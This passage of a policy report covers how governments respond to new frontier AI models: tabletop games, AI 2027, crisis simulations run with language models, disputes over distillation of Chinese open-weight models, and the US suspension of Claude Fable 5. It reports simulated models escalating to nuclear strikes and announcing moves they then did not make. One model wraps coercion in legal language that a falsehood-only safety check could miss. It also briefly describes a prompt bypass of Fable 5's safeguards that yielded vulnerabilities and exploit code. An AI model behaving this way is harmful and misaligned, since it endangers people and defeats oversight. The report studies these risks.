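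Lobbying gives companies influence over the measures governments choose. In Intelligence Rising, players representing the American government and American companies often disagreed about autonomous weapons, and settled their disputes by trading policies or resources. In *AI 2027*, the companies that want regulation are the ones losing the race. A real law that followed a competitor's release might likewise reflect commercial rivalry more than the danger of the new model.

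Companies that seek protection become more closely tied to the state. The company in Predd and colleagues' Two Moonshots exercise asks for government support, and OpenBrain accepts military and intelligence staff after the theft. Guarding a valuable model is sensible, but to the Chinese government, soldiers and intelligence officers inside a leading laboratory look much like the start of a military programme. An attack on the laboratory also becomes harder to treat as a crime against a private business.

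A company that dislikes its government's rules could also threaten to move some of its work abroad. The Intelligence Rising facilitators did not include this threat among the twelve patterns they identified, and companies in their games usually stayed loyal to their home countries. But a company has nowhere neutral to go if the only governments in a game are the United States and China, so the games are weak evidence about whether a real developer would threaten to move to a third country that offered cheap energy and light regulation.

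RAND's Business and Civil Society exercise moves furthest from the government's point of view. Its players act as business and civil society leaders facing problems caused by AI, according to a brief description in Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026). *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, earlier research and observations from five RAND exercises to suggest what such leaders could do. Developers and cloud companies could maintain separate teams for AI risk, set up formal routes for passing warnings upwards, and document why they believe a system is safe. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. Unions, employers and charities could help workers retrain and keep the public reliably informed.

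Customers and insurers could refuse to deal with a careless developer without any government order. They would be withholding what they supply, which is the second of the four stages. This could work faster than legislation, but it is less likely to work against a developer with the only model of its kind, because customers would lose more by leaving than the developer would. Cibralic and colleagues choose actions that are feasible under existing law and market conditions, but a feasible action can still be unprofitable during a race.

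*No Man's Land*, a game built by the investment firm Lux Capital, covers some of these conflicts of interest. Eight players lead American AI companies, political institutions and defence organisations, and have to weigh safety research against better technology, and commercial competition against cooperation. Because no player represents another country, the game is better suited to studying disputes within a country than a rival's response.

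### Detail and probability

A scenario with named companies, dates and committee meetings is easier to imagine than a general warning, and people tend to find what they can imagine more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) by asking two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the second event cannot be more likely than the first.

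Readers can make the same mistake with *AI 2027*. In that scenario, China centralises its computing power, steals a model and suffers a cyberattack in return. The US president then backs the leading company, a whistleblower exposes it, and the government puts it under a joint committee. If each of these six steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 12 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, the chance would be about 53 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, but any sequence of plausible events becomes less likely as it gets longer.

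Detailed scenarios are still useful, although their vividness is not evidence that they will come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their predictions only because they had made specific ones, and writing out each step forces an author to decide who acts and what they know at the time. A reader who rejects the ending can still learn from a single step, such as how a theft draws the military into a private laboratory.

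Agreement between the scenarios and the games can also mislead, because they are not independent. *AI 2027* and Intelligence Rising both feature model theft, national blocs and the threat of military action, but the people who write and play them read much of the same research and often know one another. The AI Futures Project also used tabletop exercises to develop *AI 2027*. A game that starts from the same assumptions as a scenario will tend to confirm them.

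Competing scenarios are a partial remedy, because readers are less likely to be carried away by one story when they have a different one at hand. *AI 2027* invited readers to write their own, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project published another, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Scenarios by people who disagree with the project would be even more useful, particularly if they changed one assumption at a time. One version of *AI 2027* could keep the theft but make three American companies equally advanced, and another could have the US government discover the theft six months late.

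## Simulations with language models as decision-makers

A language model starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change a single sentence to test one assumption. Human players are poorly suited to this, because officials who have played a crisis once know how it develops. Researchers use these simulations both to predict how states would behave and to test models that governments might consult in a real crisis. A result can be useful for testing the models but nearly worthless for predicting what states would do.

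### How a simulation runs

Researchers write a role for each player, usually the leader of a real or invented country, and a list of permitted actions, often with a severity score for each. Every turn, a program sends each model its role, the events so far and the list. The model outputs one action, usually with a written justification. Fixed rules or another language model then produce the consequences, which go into the next prompt. After repeating the simulation many times, the researchers compare results between models or between versions of the prompt.

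Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues set the template for these simulations in 2024 with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Language models controlled eight nations and could choose actions ranging from negotiating a trade agreement to using nuclear weapons. Each simulation began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, but the evidence is weak because only one model lacked it.

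How researchers describe the simulated countries can also determine much of the result. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests legal risk in military decisions, gives its models profiles of six fictional nations, including how each generally behaves under pressure. It acknowledges that these profiles were central in shaping its results. If a profile describes a country as aggressive and the model then attacks, the model may only have been following its instructions.

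### Deadlines and accidents in a nuclear crisis

Newer models write longer and more strategic justifications, but they still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 matches. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions matched announcements half the time for Gemini and almost three quarters of the time for the other two models.

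Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 actions, each with a score. The models were given verbal descriptions of the actions but not the scores, which run from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Returning all forces to their starting positions scores 0, all-out conventional war scores 100, and a first tactical nuclear strike scores 450.

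Nine matches had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. On the ladder, 175 corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 falls between threatening major cities and issuing a final warning. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four matches without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

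The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would end their nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. Even in the contest with the least alarming prompt, over rare earth mining rights, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one match and 725 in the other. Running one scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

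Accidents also raised GPT-5.2's figure. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the program replaced it with a more severe one 5 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the model's estimate of the risk of miscalculation. The program told only the side that made the move that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but it had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other. Using those choices instead lowers its median peak under a deadline to about 790, which is still far above 175. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, by the fourth turn of the scenario that urged the players to strike first, and Claude never reached that level.

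No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most accommodating action they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of all choices). Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules did not reward settling. Territory generally moved towards the side with the higher-scoring action, and a side won outright once it had gained enough, so a concession lost ground and brought nothing in return. Opponents also de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. The same rules make this weaker evidence that threats of sabotage would fail to deter governments, because a government that backs down can at least avoid the damage of war and keep its trade.

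### Tariffs, appeals and coercion over Greenland

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates the dispute over Greenland with actions closer to the measures governments use most. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure such as tariffs, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance. The other four were a cooperative offer, an appeal to an international institution, an appeal to values or law, and a concession.

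With a plain description of the dispute, 10.7 per cent of actions were escalatory. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, the share rose to 28.6 per cent. It rose for all eight models, least for Claude Opus 4.7 and most for Kimi K2.6. When the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the share was 10.9 per cent. Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing can offset coercive framing, but these figures come from separate games and show only that legal framing on its own barely changed the share of escalatory actions. The design also included a mixed prompt, which would better test whether one framing offsets the other.

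A more serious problem is that the headline percentages appear to include games that a real model may not have played. Adl and Williams's own check labelled 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as the output of a mock program and another 70 as uncertain, yet the number of actions they analysed matches the full set of games. If the doubtful games were spread evenly across the prompts, they could account for at most 15 points of the 18-point rise. The direction of the effect therefore probably holds, but its size is uncertain.

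Adl and Williams have much weaker evidence for another claim, that only three of the eight models ever found a peaceful way for the United States to acquire Greenland. It rests on 58 games, 49 of them in Danish or Chinese, and the check did not confirm any game in either language as genuine.

Models sometimes escalated while using legal and institutional language. In one game, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and reached the highest escalation score in a selected set of 120 games while producing few detectable lies. As its actions became more coercive, it justified them by citing norms and institutions. In another game, Gemini 3.1 Pro paired an invitation to dialogue with a coercive action. These isolated examples do not show how common the pattern is, but they do show that a safety check that looks only for false statements could miss a coercive recommendation.

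### Can models stand in for people?

The Greenland study has no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models playing the same game. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan, in which an American AI-enabled weapon later misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models were not better substitutes for people.

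A match here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. If half of 48 teams chose an action, the margin of error on that share would be about 14 percentage points, so a sizeable difference could still count as a match.

The models were worst at representing differences between people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the players hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Human groups in RAND's exercises, by contrast, divided over what they feared most, and those divisions shaped their recommendations. A simulation whose results don't change with a leader's temperament will not show how a change of president would alter the response to a foreign AI system.

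More recent models are also less varied than people. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven of them with 340 human play records from the AI development race described earlier. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. All eleven common patterns of play found in the analysis occurred among people, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. This lack of variety matters for forecasting escalation because the worst outcomes may depend on unusual responses.

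A plausible series of moves does not prove that a model kept track of the game, either. In the same study, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The full test covered only this older model, and larger ones may do better. However, most crisis simulation studies do not report such a check.

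Small changes in wording add further uncertainty. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes models' decisions, so it repeats its runs and shuffles the order of the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt's language by giving nine models the same nine rounds of history and asking only for the tenth move. Earlier choices therefore cannot explain a difference between, say, English and Japanese prompts.

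### Few simulations start with an AI deployment

Few simulations seem to involve a crisis that begins with the release, withdrawal or theft of a frontier model, and none of those described here do. For example, the game in which Red Kraken, a trained agent, played Beijing against members of Congress began with a crisis over Taiwan.

| Simulation | Starting point | Trade or legal moves | Human comparison |
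|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Disputes over territory, alliances or minerals; fear of a first strike | Sanctions, diplomatic protests | None |
| Adl and Williams | US pressure over Greenland | Tariffs and sanctions, appeals to institutions | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Naval confrontation near Taiwan | Economic sanctions | 214 experts |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | An AI development race already under way | None | 340 play records |

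The AI race game is closest to this report's subject, but its players can only develop AI safely or unsafely, so they cannot restrict chips, sue a competitor or close accounts. The Greenland game has the most suitable moves, though it groups all economic pressure into one category.

Payne's ladder shows why adding trade measures to a military simulation is not enough. It scores comprehensive sanctions at 30 and large military exercises at 40, whereas Kahn put a worldwide embargo well above a large conventional war. The scores also help decide who gains territory in Payne's game, so sanctions are less effective than almost any military action. A simulated government would therefore have little reason to respond to a new AI model with a chip ban, even if a real government would do that first. A better simulation would let a ban take effect over months and let AI developers and third countries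 respond to it.

### Predicting states and testing advisers

Running a simulation many times measures the models' behaviour more precisely, but it does not show how governments would behave. Adl and Williams's 3,604 games are a large sample, but only of the behaviour of eight models. Payne argues that simulation can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning, but for a severe crisis over AI there is almost nothing to calibrate against. At present, these simulations are better at suggesting sequences of events for human experts to examine than at estimating how likely those sequences are.

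Simulations are more promising for testing a model as an adviser, because the model's own behaviour matters there and need not resemble a person's. In such a test, sensitivity to wording is itself a finding. If the Greenland result holds, an official who describes a rival's chip rule as coercion could get more aggressive advice than a colleague who describes the same rule as a trade dispute. Officials who believe they have only months to stop a rival from reaching AGI might also put a deadline in their prompts, and Payne's results give some reason to worry about the advice they would get.

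Telling models to be careful may not prevent escalation. Lamparth and colleagues gave the models the president's priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these priorities in the prompt than without them. It may have put protecting service members ahead of avoiding escalation, as instructed, but an official who had asked for restraint would not have expected that result.

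A useful test would also have to resemble how officials use the model. A model that plays a president in a game may respond differently when an analyst asks it to compare three options, and a new version may behave differently again. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It considers two states that have signed an arms control agreement but each rely on their own model when making decisions. Each government could test its own model in simulated crises, but it would probably know very little about the other's.

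## The record: responses to Chinese open-weight models

Two of the best-documented cases of governments responding to new AI models began with Chinese open-weight releases, DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. After each release, American technology shares fell, US companies or officials alleged copying, and politicians called for restrictions. Some of the measures that followed were direct responses, but governments had been preparing others for months or years.

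### DeepSeek's R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced one four months earlier and kept its weights private. DeepSeek reported similar scores in mathematics and coding, charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price and let anyone download the weights. On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its market value, almost $600 billion, because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips.

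Governments acted within weeks, mostly against DeepSeek's chatbot app, which sent users' data to servers in China.

| Government | Date in 2025 | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Privacy regulator orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about its handling of data |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Ban on use by government agencies | Data leaks and information security |
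| Texas | 31 January | Ban on state government devices | Data harvesting by the Chinese state |
| Australia | 4 February | Removal from federal systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea | 15 February | Privacy regulator halts new downloads of the app | Shortcomings under privacy law |

R1's release clearly caused these measures. They all named DeepSeek, came within 26 days of the release and were based on concerns about its app. Taiwan, Texas and Australia could act quickly partly because they had already removed the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices. But the bans did not cover the model's weights. Microsoft added R1 to its own cloud service on 29 January, so customers could use the model without sending data to China.

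China's foreign ministry replied in early February that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and it objected to what it called the overstretching of national security. It announced no countermeasures, so this exchange did not escalate further.

The link between R1 and tighter American technology controls is weaker. On 29 January, the leaders of the House committee on China urged the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. The government restricted it in April, but officials had been considering that step since the Biden administration. In March, the Commerce Department added 80 organisations to the Entity List, which bars those on it from receiving US technology without government authorisation. According to TRT Global's *US targets China's AI and tech firms in latest trade restrictions*, they included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence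 and subsidiaries of the computer maker Inspur. The department accused the AI and computing organisations of serving users close to China's military industry. DeepSeek was not added, and Inspur's parent company had been on the list since 2023, so R1 probably had little to do with the choice of targets.

R1 had a clearer effect on other AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 27 January that the company would bring forward some releases. It launched o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that the launch would come around the end of January, so the date is poor evidence of a response. Its change of policy on open weights is better evidence. Altman wrote on 31 January that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. The company announced an open-weight model in March and released two in August, its first open-weight language models since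 2019.

In China, Alibaba and Baidu responded to DeepSeek by moving faster or by copying its strategy. Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday. Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, said in February that it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next model series.

OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* in late January that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms of service forbid using distillation to build a competing model. DeepSeek gave a fuller answer in September 2025, in supplementary material to its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, some of what looked like copying may have been accidental.

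### The distillation dispute

Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

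Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the best known of the three but accounted for under 1 per cent of the total. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, producing examples that could teach another model to reason. Others had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as the reward signal in another model's training. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

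Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but does not reproduce the underlying records. The company also had a policy interest. It supports export controls on chips and argued that rapid Chinese progress should not count as evidence against the controls because some of that progress came from American models.

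Even if every attribution is correct, the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved a model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese laboratory relies on distillation. Distillation is also common and often legitimate, as Anthropic acknowledges. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

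The US government responded about two months later. On 22 April, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and on 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints. In it, the government promised to share intelligence with developers, help them improve their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web noted that the memo was not an executive order or a binding regulation and came with no sanctions. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message the day after the memo.

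These steps belong to the first of the four stages, assess and warn. Asia Times reported that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, acknowledged in the memo that models made by covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the campaign differently, as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Both concerns may have motivated the campaign, because a capability taken from a closed model can spread much further once a developer publishes the copy's weights.

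### Kimi K3 and the July threat

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and performs well at a lower price than many competitors, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that the White House accused Moonshot of theft a week after K3 set off a fall in US technology shares. Kratsios said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, switching between access methods to avoid detection. NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models* reported that he also alleged the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used such systems in Thailand.

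Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation in the same week. The administration objected to how Moonshot had allegedly built K3, so it could punish the company without restricting open models in general.

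Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This explanation and the accusation could both be partly true. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, only weeks before K3 appeared. A model as large as K3 normally takes months to develop its basic capabilities, so Fable's answers could have influenced mainly the final stage of training, when a developer refines how the model performs particular tasks. Kratsios cited information held by the government, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much Fable's answers contributed.

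China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called the American approach "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry argued that Chinese models had appeared around the same time as leading American ones, and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It said China would take "all necessary measures" against action that substantially harmed its interests.

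The ministry's first argument counts against the idea that Chinese developers simply wait for American models and copy them, but it does not rule out rapid distillation late in training. Its charge of a double standard has some merit because American developers also use distillation. But downloading published weights under a permissive licence differs from using fraudulent accounts to get around a ban.

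Beijing's threat was credible because it had retaliated only weeks before. In June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies with alleged military links, China restricted exports to American defence firms, according to OPB's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026). China's finance ministry also barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, without giving a reason. The July statement came amid a wider trade dispute, and on the same day the commerce ministry protested against a new American tariff of 12.5 per cent on Chinese goods.

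### What became of the threat

The government could add Moonshot to the Entity List under existing powers, and it had considered listing other Chinese developers well before K3. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), citing Reuters, dates the approval to 2025. The administration held off to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. K3 may have strengthened the case for a listing.

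The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could authorise financial sanctions because it lets the president block foreign property after declaring a national emergency. The proposed Model Theft Act would add a dedicated procedure, giving the executive branch 180 days to assess which organisations had extracted capabilities from American models. The executive branch would publish a list of them, and an export control committee would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to block their property. Just Security favours this discretion because Washington could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stopped its campaigns. After the congressional committee vote in April, the bill still needed to pass both houses and receive the president's signature.

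No Chinese developer appears to have been listed or sanctioned for distillation by early December 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a detailed Reuters report of 26 November carried in The Business Times, covers the pressures facing Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) but mentions no such measure.

The State Department did sanction five Chinese companies on 19 October, but over a different kind of copying, the theft of AI trade secrets. They were Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of the theft; MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor; and three related entities. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money, which MiraclePlus denies, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

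The legal basis for the sanctions was US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which authorises sanctions on foreign persons involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The Treasury notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks the US property of one MiraclePlus fund and prohibits transactions with it, except for imports of goods. Ding left Google in December 2023 and prosecutors charged him in 2024, so the case did not begin as a response to R1 or K3. His sentencing in September more likely explains the timing of the sanctions. The law would probably be harder to use against distillation, because the government would have to show that answers available to paying customers contained trade secrets.

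Beijing again promised "necessary measures", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A week after the sanctions, the commerce ministry published draft rules on protecting Chinese trade secrets. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the rules would let the ministry bar foreign entities that infringe those secrets from trading with China or making new investments there, even before the expected harm occurs. Washington's action probably affected the timing of the rules more than their content. Their similarity to the American law suggests a reply, but a week is a short time to draft such rules, and Beijing had already expanded its protection of trade secrets in June and proposed new limits on technology exports three days before the sanctions.

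On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the American measure that most threatens Moonshot, a rule restricting the computing power that overseas data centres can rent to Chinese companies. K3 was at most a contributing cause of the rule. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) traces a House bill on remote access to 2025, before K3 existed. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the rule to reports of chip smuggling and to pressure on the commerce secretary. But Kratsios's allegation about Thailand made Moonshot a prominent example of the gap the rule was meant to close.

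### Why the next model becomes the target

Nobody can recall K3, so punishing Moonshot can only deter others or slow the company's next model, and much of the harm may fall on K3's users.

Many of those users are American. Singh, citing *Nikkei Asia*, reports that between February and July Chinese models accounted for at least 30 per cent of weekly business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models. China's commerce ministry said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off access. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise difficult legal questions for US firms that have built products on Chinese weights. Banning the models from government devices causes little disruption by comparison, which helps explain why governments could do it so readily in 2025.

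American developers can make the next model harder to build by withholding their own models' answers. In September, Anthropic reported almost 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that stronger safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and had slowed Moonshot. One said Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is true, safeguards at two companies partly shifted distillation to other companies' models.

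Limits on computing power may have a larger but later effect. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation mainly affects the refinement of intermediate releases, while restricting rented computing power affects the large training runs behind flagship models. According to Reuters, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

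How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months on its index of general capability, while the UK AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months. Both estimates predate K3, and the gap varies by skill. Axios reports that a joint evaluation published in July 2026 by the institute and its American counterpart found K3 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than other frontier models. Governments worried mainly about hacking therefore had more time than K3's coding ability suggested.

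If each of a developer's new models is six months behind the frontier at release, and it releases one every six months, its best model is on average nine months behind. If it releases one a year, the average is 12 months, so doubling the interval adds only three months. The effect on the whole field could be even smaller. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. If one of those systems can train a competitive model, another Chinese developer could release that model's weights while Moonshot is still waiting for computing power.

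## The record: restricting access to the most capable models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers, instead of publishing the weights, can turn users away at any time, and a government can order it to do so. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by groups based in China or other countries where it does not sell its models. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer be a customer. Unlike this ownership rule, the restrictions of 2026 depended on what the model could do.

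### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally, either to Americans or to foreigners. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), the company claimed that the model outperformed people at some cybersecurity tasks and could be dangerous if misused. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to organisations responsible for critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws.

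Much of the software the partners were checking also runs in China, so the programme created the kind of security dilemma Jervis described. In early June, press reports claimed that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the ability of models like Mythos to strengthen cyberattacks worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. RAND's Cyber Surprise exercises had used a similar scenario, except that China had the superior system. The Cairo Review says that Mythos was the main reason a dialogue on frontier AI was under discussion when the two presidents met in Beijing in mid-May.

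### Why Washington suspended Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

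Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

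Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Businesses that had built Fable into their software also lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

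Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

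Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got from other models. But Anthropic had the most to lose, and its tests covered only what the bypass had produced so far. Officials could reasonably have worried about what else the bypass might expose, because Anthropic considered the underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws.

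The government has made less of its case public. S&P Global reports that Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model.

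China was probably part of the concern but not the immediate cause. DW reports that American officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence services, including Russia's and China's, could use advanced models to find flaws in software. The Cairo Review says officials may have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos's capabilities, but that this was probably not their main reason. The order also treated a British bank the same as a Chinese military laboratory, which suggests general alarm about the model.

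### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else remained barred, and Fable 5 was still under the original order. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, while it worked with the government on wider access, including for foreign partners.

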